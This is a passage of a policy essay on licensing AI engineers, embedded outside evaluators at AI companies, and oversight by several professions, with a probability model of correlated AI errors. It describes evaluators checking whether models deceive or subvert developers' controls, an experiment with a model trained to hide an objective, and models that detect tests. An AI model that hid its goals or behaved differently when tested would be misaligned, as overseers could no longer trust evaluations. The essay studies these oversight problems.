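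More recent advice covers firms as well as individuals. ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), a report for engineering companies, argues that they must manage the whole organisation's abilities as well as the technology. Seals are also vulnerable to outright fraud. In May 2026, the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors warned on its website of a significant rise in reports of fraudulently sealed work for sale on freelance marketplaces. The board did not attribute the rise to AI, but AI could make such work look more convincing. Officials can check a seal against the register of licensed engineers, but they also need to confirm that the engineer named on it did the work.

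### Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes making AI engineering a licensed profession. The federal government would create a licensing board, and engineers would need its licence to build commercial AI. Candidates would study at accredited universities and prove their competence. The board would enforce technical and ethical standards, and engineers who broke them could face fines, suspension or the loss of their licence. They could also face malpractice suits.

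Sharma recognises that such a board could protect its own members. She suggests giving half its seats to people who do not practise AI engineering, and possibly leaving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. This would avoid the kind of control that dentists had in North Carolina.

Her best example is the rush to build AI tools during the Covid pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of systems to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. One review she cites examined 62 of them and found none fit for clinical use. Reviewers blamed basic errors in how developers had trained and tested their systems. For instance, testing a model on the same scans it learned from produces a high score that is little evidence of how well it will work on new patients.

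The example also helps answer the most common objection, that knowledge of AI changes too fast to certify. Keeping test data separate from training data was good practice long before ChatGPT and still is. A licence could cover lasting principles like this, along with record-keeping and the duty to report dangerous faults, without testing anyone on current software.

Sharma's own replies are less convincing. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) argues that practitioners can update standards faster than government regulators, and that even crude minimum standards prevent the worst practices. The second point is sound, and the first may be true. But her model of careful standard-setting is the American psychiatrists' diagnostic manual, and one edition of it took six years to write, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. The board would also have to retest licence holders regularly to keep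 them current as standards change, and many established professions have avoided such retesting.

In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) saw the appeal of the idea but was not sure it was feasible. Part of the difficulty is deciding whom to license. Sharma would let the board decide whether collecting training data or testing a model counts as AI engineering. She would exempt research laboratories and open-source projects because they do not build products for the public. But companies do much of their riskiest work before a product exists, and could call it research. Businesses can also turn an open model into a product within days of downloading it.

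Sharma expects a licence to make it easier for engineers to resist their employers. An engineer told to skip a safety test could refuse by saying that obeying might end their career. This would help, especially while skilled AI engineers can easily find other jobs. Boeing's experience suggests that it would not be enough, since the FAA's representatives also had a duty that should have come before the company's schedule. Sharma's scheme would need protections like those in the 2020 aviation law, including penalties for managers who interfere.

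The malpractice part of the proposal is also disputed. American courts have generally refused to recognise computer malpractice, partly because programmers have no licence or binding professional standards. Licensing could change that, and Sharma points out that engineers would benefit from being judged by their profession's customary practice. Bryan Choi, in *AI Malpractice* (2024), favours strict liability for now, so that injured people would not have to prove carelessness. He would move to a professional standard later, for questions on which experts disagree. His order seems better for injured people, because while the field has few agreed practices, a defendant can too easily find an expert who will call almost any decision reasonable.

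### Who is in charge when AI writes the code

Sharma's plan assumes that licensed people build AI systems, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In October 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a conference that AI was already writing 90% of the code inside the company, as he had predicted. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that almost all of OpenAI's new code came from people who used its coding agent, Codex. Altman's claim is weaker, because someone who uses Codex may still write part of the code by hand.

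A licence that mainly certifies programming skill would therefore cover a shrinking part of the job. AI may also be able to pass some of the tests. A 2023 study cited in SGH's *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence and Its Use by AEC Design Professionals* (2024) found that GPT-4 scored about 75%, potentially a pass, on questions from the general engineering exam, which had put many programmers off getting a licence.

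An engineer who directs AI agents cannot realistically supervise them by reading all their code. If the engineer carefully reads 300 lines an hour for four hours a day, and the agents produce 20,000 lines a day, the engineer will read 6% of them. Responsible charge has never required an engineer to repeat every calculation, but it does require control over the important decisions. For an AI model, these include what data to train it on, which dangerous abilities to test for, and what result would stop its release.

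Even an engineer who made all these decisions would not understand the finished model as well as a bridge designer understands a bridge. A designer can calculate how much weight a beam will hold, but developers rely on tests because they cannot yet calculate how a large model will respond to every request. A seal on an AI model should therefore certify only that named tests took place and that the model met stated limits, because a broader seal would give the false assurance that worried ACM in 1999.

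Sharma would license everyone who builds commercial AI, which goes further than the rules for bridges. A state could start by requiring one licensed engineer to be in responsible charge of each major release, whether people or AI agents wrote the code. The regulator would approve the appointment, as the FAA now does at Boeing, and the company would need the regulator's consent to dismiss the engineer or cut the engineer's pay. Outside testers could check the engineer's evidence. The law would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, or the company could put off the engineer's decision by delaying the public release.

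## Outside evaluators of AI companies

A licensed engineer who approved an AI release would need someone outside the company to check the evidence. A small occupation, whose members are usually called evaluators, already does similar work and requires no licence. Evaluators measure what a model can do, look for signs that it deceives its developers, and judge whether the company's precautions would work.

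### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, companies often gave evaluators only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, one such evaluator, considers this too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a company may use a dangerous model internally long before selling it. Safety also depends heavily on how well the company monitors its models, which no test of the model alone can measure.

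On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. METR is a non-profit that began as a project of another research organisation and became independent in 2023. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

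Anthropic likens the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is generous to the team. In 2012 the regulator of America's national banks had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase, with legal powers to inspect its records, but they failed to stop a London trading desk from losing more than $6 billion.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in September, but the programme the company announced on 16 November was narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, as saying that none of the four could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts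 Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

The table describes the five arrangements, using terms that the evaluators have published or that *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits on publication |
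|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models and how far AI is speeding up its research | Anthropic may require redactions but cannot block a report |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by reward | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls | As for METR, and Apollo needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what employees say |
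| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar faults | As for METR, and Transluce may publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

The restriction on Transluce is serious because internal use is a main reason for having evaluators on site. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. People with authority over OpenAI can therefore read them, but the public cannot.

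Payment is less of a problem for outside evaluators than for auditors. METR took no money from Anthropic for an assessment between August and October, though Anthropic provided free access to its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR had other funding. In August, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Transluce also accepts no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing.

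Evaluators rely on the companies they examine to give them access, as much as auditors rely on their clients to pay them fees. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals, which may embarrass OpenAI but does not oblige it to grant the access.

Goodfire is in the most awkward position. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, but investors would not trust an accounting firm to audit a company that had just tried to buy the firm. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work.

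The companies can also let these arrangements lapse. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, and Apollo's team of six will stay for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have both pledged to the White House to work with outside evaluators, but that pledge does not protect any particular evaluator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is no meaningful check at all, because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Anthropic could do that, but calling METR no meaningful check goes too far, because METR has published conclusions that Anthropic had reason to dislike.

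### What METR could and could not establish

METR has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions without accepting that the company had proved them. In May 2026, for example, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the danger that its models could automate research. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this" (METR, 2026).

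In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, judged that this was probably true, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. That reassurance will weaken as models improve. The reviewers also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that such methods would detect a higher risk.

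This review came before the new access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though the review appeared without redactions. Even this limited access was useful, because the internal version included examples, missing from the public one, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

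For the much more extensive August–October assessment, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though Bot Mutiny notes that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or three times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

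METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep confidential information from reaching other AI developers. As a result, readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR was free to say that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

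Legislators have not seen the evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined. He then requested a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Anthropic's concern about competitors is a good reason not to publish the evidence, but a much weaker reason to withhold it from everyone in government. A specialist regulator with a legal duty of secrecy would be a safer recipient than a committee of politicians, but neither Britain nor the United States has given a regulator that role.

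### How evaluators differ from a licensed profession

In Abbott's terms, evaluators diagnose problems but do not treat them. METR can conclude that a model is dangerous, but the company decides how to respond, so METR has at most advisory jurisdiction.

Nobody licenses evaluators or requires them to pass an entry exam. Anthropic looks for expertise and independence, and does not want evaluators to own shares in the company they examine. OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These criteria are sensible, but the companies apply them, so each company decides who may examine it. Freidson thought a profession had to stop clients from hiring whomever they pleased, and evaluators are far from being able to do that.

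Evaluators have begun to write shared standards, mainly for the conditions under which they work. The AI Evaluator Forum has published one, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to document the conditions of its pilot. Methods are less settled. Two teams testing whether a model would resist human control may choose completely different tests, whereas two auditors confirming a bank balance will do it in much the same way.

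Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing this risk. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled ways to measure it and that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify. Cotra says evaluators should instead investigate as scientists do and publish as much evidence as possible. Outside scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Anthropic's redactions about six weeks later were a setback for this plan.

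Outside evaluators also have no disciplinary body to punish mistakes that endanger the public. An evaluator who is too lenient risks only criticism, and only if somebody notices, whereas one who leaks a company's secrets can expect the company to withdraw access and perhaps sue.

Such a body could set rules on conflicts of interest. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to stop evaluating Anthropic if it followed the independence rules for accountants. That may be true, but the field is so small that strict rules would also exclude many of the people who can do the work.

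### Plans for certification and licensing

In its *Trusted Third-Party AI Assurance Roadmap* of September 2025, the British government considered how to make AI assurance a profession. This work includes testing the most advanced models, but also, for example, checking whether a bank's lending software discriminates against some applicants. In 2024 the government estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance and that 84 of them specialised in it. The firms' customers often cannot tell a careful assessment from a superficial one, the same information asymmetry that led states to license doctors.

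The roadmap compared three ways of improving quality: certifying or registering individuals, certifying the procedures they follow, and accrediting their firms. It favoured starting with individuals, because the other two depend more on technical standards that are still immature. Before any certification, the government planned to convene a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills that assurance work requires. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

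Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has focused on the leading AI developers. He founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on standards for audits but does not carry them out. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, auditors examine a company's systems for a limited period and accept some of its information without verifying it. At the highest, they check continuously and would probably detect it if the company tried to deceive them.

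A scale like this would help people interpret METR's reports. A finding of low risk based on reading a company's own document deserves less confidence than the same finding based on eleven weeks with its staff and data. But the levels measure how thorough an audit is, so an incompetent team with excellent access could still produce a misleading report.

Some state legislators have proposed licensing outside evaluators. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and revoke the designation of any body that did the job badly. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injuries. Bills in other states call such bodies independent verification organisations.

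Bills of this kind would give evaluators the market shelter that Larson considered essential to a profession, because only licensed bodies could issue the valuable certificate. The bills could also recreate the auditors' conflict of interest. If developers choose and pay their certifiers, lenient certifiers will attract business, and people injured by a badly tested model may then lose compensation. The threat of losing a licence would restrain certifiers only if the state regularly repeated some of their tests.

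Anthropic has proposed a federal bill that would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The company had been circulating the draft in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026, a day after Anthropic announced METR's access. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent. Safety advocates thought this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. METR's October review illustrates the problem with such a high threshold, because serious doubts about a company's evidence do not prove that danger is imminent.

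### Whether evaluators should need a licence

Licensing could make evaluators more independent. The licensing body could forbid them to own shares in AI companies or to take a job at a company they had recently examined. OpenAI's protocols already provide for conflict disclosures and "cool off" periods, but a company can relax its own protocols. A public body could apply the same rules to every company and investigate complaints.

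Licensing could also guarantee a minimum level of skill, and evaluators could take a more realistic exam than doctors do. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, while the fourth, which could use the model but not inspect its internals or training data, failed. A licensing body could set similar exercises and fail teams that missed too many hidden faults. The experiment also suggests that certifying individuals may not be enough, because even a very skilled evaluator may find little without good access.

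The shortage of experts is a practical objection to licensing evaluators. METR is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its first long assessment used fewer than three full-time people. If a new licence excluded a quarter of experienced evaluators, companies might wait months for an assessment or release models without one.

A deeper problem is that evaluation methods are still unsettled. An exam written now might test techniques that stop working within a year, for instance because new models can detect the tests. A licence could also give false reassurance, as ACM feared when it rejected licensing for software engineers. A government that required a licensed evaluator's approval might treat that approval as proof of safety, even though METR was not confident that current methods would reveal a higher risk.

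Early firms could also capture the licensing system. The obvious people to write the exam work at METR, Apollo and a few similar organisations, and they might in good faith define competence as what they already do. A university group with a better method might then have to spend a year learning the old one. Giving outsiders most of the seats on the licensing body would help, but those outsiders would still depend on the established firms for technical advice, as the FRC did when it wrote its guidance on AI in audits.

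These objections are strong enough to rule out an exam-based licence for now, but most of them do not apply to rules on independence and access. A law could require large AI developers to admit evaluators from a public register. To join, an organisation would have to disclose its funding, its staff's ties to AI companies and every condition a company had placed on its reports. The regulator would assign evaluators to companies, and a company that objected to somebody on security grounds would have to explain why.

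The regulator would also receive every report unredacted, under a duty of secrecy, so a company could protect its secrets from competitors without hiding evidence from the government. Registered teams could regularly take part in exercises with hidden faults, and the regulator could publish how many faults each team found. After a few years, those results would be a basis for deciding whether a licensing exam was worthwhile and what it should test.

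## Whether many professions make independent checks on AI

Under distributed oversight, many separate bodies can each refuse or penalize a use of AI. The argument for it starts from the fact that outside evaluators test a few companies' models, but doctors, lawyers, auditors and engineers use those models every day. These professionals owe duties to patients, courts, investors and the public, not to the company that made the model. Each can refuse to use an AI system or report a fault in it, so a failure has to get past several people before it does widespread harm.

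Suppose a language model sometimes misreads British dates, taking 3/4 to mean 4 March instead of 3 April. A doctor might notice that an injection appears in the record a month too early. A solicitor might notice a wrong court deadline, and an auditor might notice a sale recorded in the wrong quarter.

Sometimes several professionals check the same decision, as when a doctor approves a prescription and a pharmacist dispenses it. An error by the AI then puts the patient at risk only if both miss it. More often, professionals use the same model for unrelated work. An auditor who notices that the model got a date wrong can protect her own client, but she helps the doctor's patients only if she reports the fault to someone who can get it corrected for all users.

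### Pasquale's case for keeping professionals

In *The New Laws of Robotics*, an excerpt from a 2020 book, the law professor Frank Pasquale proposes four rules for people who build AI and robots. Their systems should complement professionals rather than replace them, should not pass as human, should not intensify zero-sum arms races, and should always identify their creators, controllers and owners. The first and last rules matter most for oversight because they keep an expert involved and make clear who is responsible for the system.

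Pasquale's argument is mainly about power. In an interview with Lawrence Joseph for the magazine Commonweal, he said that professions at their best "distribute power over a sector to labor", so that investors and politicians do not control it alone. Few firms have the data and money to build a robot doctor, and those firms would gain great influence over medicine. More developers could make tools that assist doctors, and those developers would be more likely to treat doctors as partners. In an earlier essay, *Automation should complement professional expertise, not replace it*, he argued that doctors and lawyers should be able to inspect the data that go into their software and restrict where it is used.

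This argument does not depend on doctors being more accurate than AI, so more accurate AI would not refute it. But many of the tools that assist professionals now run on models from a few large companies, so those companies hold much of the power that Pasquale wanted to spread. His first rule could also protect a reviewer who makes a good system's results worse.

The rule does guard against dismissing the reviewers too early. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, according to *Humanizing Automation*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology. If the schools had done so, hospitals would now have fewer people able to check the software.

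### Human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union legally requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. *Article 14*, the main rule, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias.

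The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If an organisation has reason to think a system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and a public authority. The auditor with the wrong date would then have somewhere to send her report, if the law classed her software as high-risk.

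These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives their start dates as 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* says that an amending law postponed the duties in July 2026, days before the original start date.

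The Act requires overseers to be competent, but not to belong to a profession. A bank could appoint an employee who has no licence to lose and owes a duty only to the bank. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the law divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI and the organisations that use it. Making overseers aware of the bias may achieve little, since people often keep following an AI's advice after noticing its errors.

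The Act comes closest to requiring several independent checks in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds little if both people tend to make the same mistakes.

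### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Professionals who consult the same few models may all miss the same faults. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop variety and can lose all of it to one disease. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan analysed the case of employers who use the same algorithm to choose staff.

Using different models makes checks only partly independent, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a larger comparison of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models,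 even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a low standard of comparison, because people and models both find some wrong answers more tempting than others. Good models will also appear to share a mistake if the answer key is wrong. The practical effect of shared errors could still be large. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so shared errors explain only part of the difference.

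Using one model to check another has a similar weakness. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models as graders of other models' written answers, without an answer key. The graders favoured models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One model from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions. A law firm that has one model check another's draft could be falsely reassured because the two models make similar mistakes.

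Newer models have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions without internet access. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but voting could not identify which one.

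Multiple-choice tests may understate how often all models fail on the same question, because with enough models one will probably guess correctly. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested this on 79 science questions. At least one model answered each question correctly when options were given, but all the models failed the same ten when Chen removed the options. On open-ended mathematics, 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same 17 of 330 problems. The open-ended results are more relevant to professional work, which rarely comes with a list of possible answers.

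Some pairs of models fail differently. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared leading models on 62 tasks. Most deviated on much the same tasks, with an average correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between Claude and Gemini was only 0.12. Yet *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between the errors of older Claude and Gemini models when they forecast real events. Two models may therefore fail almost independently at one task and not at another. In programming, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, the reverse of what Kim and Goel found. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers can overstate diversity, and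 that auditors need to measure how the models behave.

### Four checks with a common cause

Suppose an AI system recommends an unsafe combination of drugs. A doctor, a pharmacist, a hospital safety engineer and an outside auditor each check it, and each misses this kind of fault with probability *q* = 0.2. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all four miss it is *q*⁴, or 0.16%.

Now suppose that in a share *c* = 0.3 of cases the four checks have a common cause, because everyone asks the same language model whether the combination is safe. In those cases, they all miss the fault together with probability 0.2 or all catch it. In the other cases, their mistakes are independent. The chance that all four miss the fault is:

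*cq* + (1 − *c*)*q*⁴ = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.0016 ≈ 6.1%

About 611 out of 10,000 unsafe recommendations would get through, instead of 16. The table shows how the result depends on the number of checks.

| Number of checks | Independent (*c* = 0) | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 6.1% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 2.0% | 6.0% |

With a common cause in 30% of cases, doubling the number of checks from four to eight barely lowers the failure rate, which cannot fall below *cq*, or 6%, however many professionals take part. Reducing *c* to 0.1 would lower it much more than adding four people.

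These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody appears to have measured *c* for real professions. Kim and colleagues found that two models agree 60% of the time when both are wrong, but that figure is not an estimate of *c* because it doesn't measure how often they are wrong together.

Extra checks also cause false alarms. If each of four independent reviewers wrongly rejects 5% of good recommendations and any one of them can block treatment, about 18.5% of good recommendations will be blocked. This is another reason to get a second opinion before an objection overrules the AI.

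### Making the checks more independent

A hospital could reduce *c* by checking its AI system with a different model, chosen for how well it does on the cases the first model gets wrong. That may not be the most accurate model overall. When Chen compared models of similar accuracy, combining answers from three different models did about 2.7 percentage points better than combining three answers from the best one. Mixing models of unequal quality usually made the results worse, since weaker models could outvote a strong one.

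Checks made without AI can be valuable even if they are less accurate. Suppose the auditor in the example stops using AI and misses 40% of faults instead of 20%, but makes mistakes unrelated to the others'. The chance that all four miss a fault falls from 6.1% to about 2.6%. Hospitals could get some of this benefit by having one reviewer record a conclusion before seeing any AI's answer.

People's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors. The three models in Spiro's study had an average error correlation of 0.77 on 568 forecasting questions, whereas Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro found no clear sign that the models had influenced skilled forecasters after ChatGPT appeared, although the study was too small to rule out a modest effect. But even unaided people may not be fully independent of AI. Before ChatGPT, forecasters' errors already varied across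 topics in a similar way to the models' errors, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing, although that comparison covered only five topics.

The checks can also fail together for reasons unrelated to which model people use, such as missing information. In Utah's pilot, for example, neither the AI nor the pharmacist usually has the patient's laboratory results. An AI tool can also create such a gap by leaving something out. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 media professionals, some of whom used AI to find sources. An editor who approves the finished article cannot see which sources the tool never offered. A reviewer therefore needs access to the original material, not just the AI's summary of it.

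Data on outcomes are even more independent. A hospital admission is evidence of a bad prescription even if everyone who read it thought it was safe. This evidence comes too late for the first patients, but it can reveal a mistake that every reviewer shares. Professionals often never learn the outcome, so a health service or court system would have to send it to them.

### What licensing boards can demand

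Professional bodies also need the capacity to act on what their members find. For *Regulating in a Digital Age*, Adams and Leslie (2026) surveyed 119 people involved in professional regulation in Canada, mostly in health care, and interviewed 12. Over half said their regulator had revised its standards of practice since 2020 because of new technology, and 86% expected further changes. Only 31% agreed that keeping up was difficult.

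They were less confident about AI, and only 16% agreed that it would make governing practice easier. One interviewee's organisation had no AI policies and was not working on any, which the interviewee admitted "might be a problem".

The survey took place in early 2024, so many of these regulators have probably written AI policies since. Its sample also wasn't representative, and several respondents may have worked for the same regulator. Regulators of health professions also have little influence over how companies develop AI, a more basic limit that Adams and Leslie mention and that the survey's age does not affect. A medical board can discipline a doctor for using a model carelessly, but it cannot order the model's maker to hand over test results, because it does not license the maker.

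Boards can still influence vendors indirectly through their members. A medical board could allow doctors to rely on an AI system for prescribing only if the vendor disclosed its error rates, gave notice of updates and reported serious faults. A large vendor might ignore the board of one small province but would find it harder to ignore every board in the country. Boards have cooperated on technology before. Adams and Leslie note that legal regulators in 40 American states have adopted similar wording on lawyers' duty to understand technology. However, that duty binds only lawyers. American boards run by practitioners would also need proper state supervision before adopting rules that shut out particular products.

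### One product regulator instead

A single product regulator would avoid several of these problems. It could demand data from the maker, test a model on far more cases than any practitioner sees, and stop a dangerous version everywhere at once. It could also employ specialists whom a small licensing board could not afford.

MedTech Europe, the trade association for device makers in Europe, wants to handle medical AI within the existing device rules. Its *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* argues that the risk of an AI-enabled glucose monitor is inseparable from the device, so a separate assessment of the AI would duplicate work without making patients safer. The association says that human oversight would still be required.

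Critics doubt that the protection would be as strong. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argues that device law assesses products but does not fully address the risks specific to AI, and that adding the AI Act's safeguards to device law would depend on later rules with no guaranteed date. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) makes a similar point about two proposals to reduce the Act's control over medical devices. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), a political agreement in May kept medical AI in the high-risk category, but the device rules could still become the main framework after a coming revision.

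MedTech Europe's argument is strongest for a product with one purpose, such as a glucose monitor. A regulator cannot test a general-purpose model for every use a doctor, solicitor or engineer may find for it, or observe whether a doctor approves its answers without reading them. Central approval is also a single check, so a gap in the regulator's tests affects everyone who relies on that approval.

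| Arrangement | What it would probably catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| One product regulator | Faults that show up in large tests, including rare ones | Unsuitable uses, careless supervision and anything the tests leave out |
| Many professions using the same few models | Answers that conflict with what a professional knows about the client | Mistakes that the professionals' own AI tools share |
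| Many professions with some unaided checks and outcome data | Many of those shared mistakes, though sometimes only after harm | Rare faults that each profession sees only once or twice |
| A product regulator that also collects professionals' reports | Rare faults scattered across professions | Harm that nobody recognises or reports |

The last arrangement would suit the model that misreads dates. A regulator could find the fault before release if it thought to test the model on documents from several countries. Otherwise, the first evidence might be four complaints about doctors, three about solicitors and two about auditors, each looking like one person's carelessness. Professional bodies could send such cases, without clients' names, to a shared register, where the product regulator could look for patterns. Each report would have to include the model and version involved, or nobody could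 tell that the same model was behind the doctor's error and the solicitor's.
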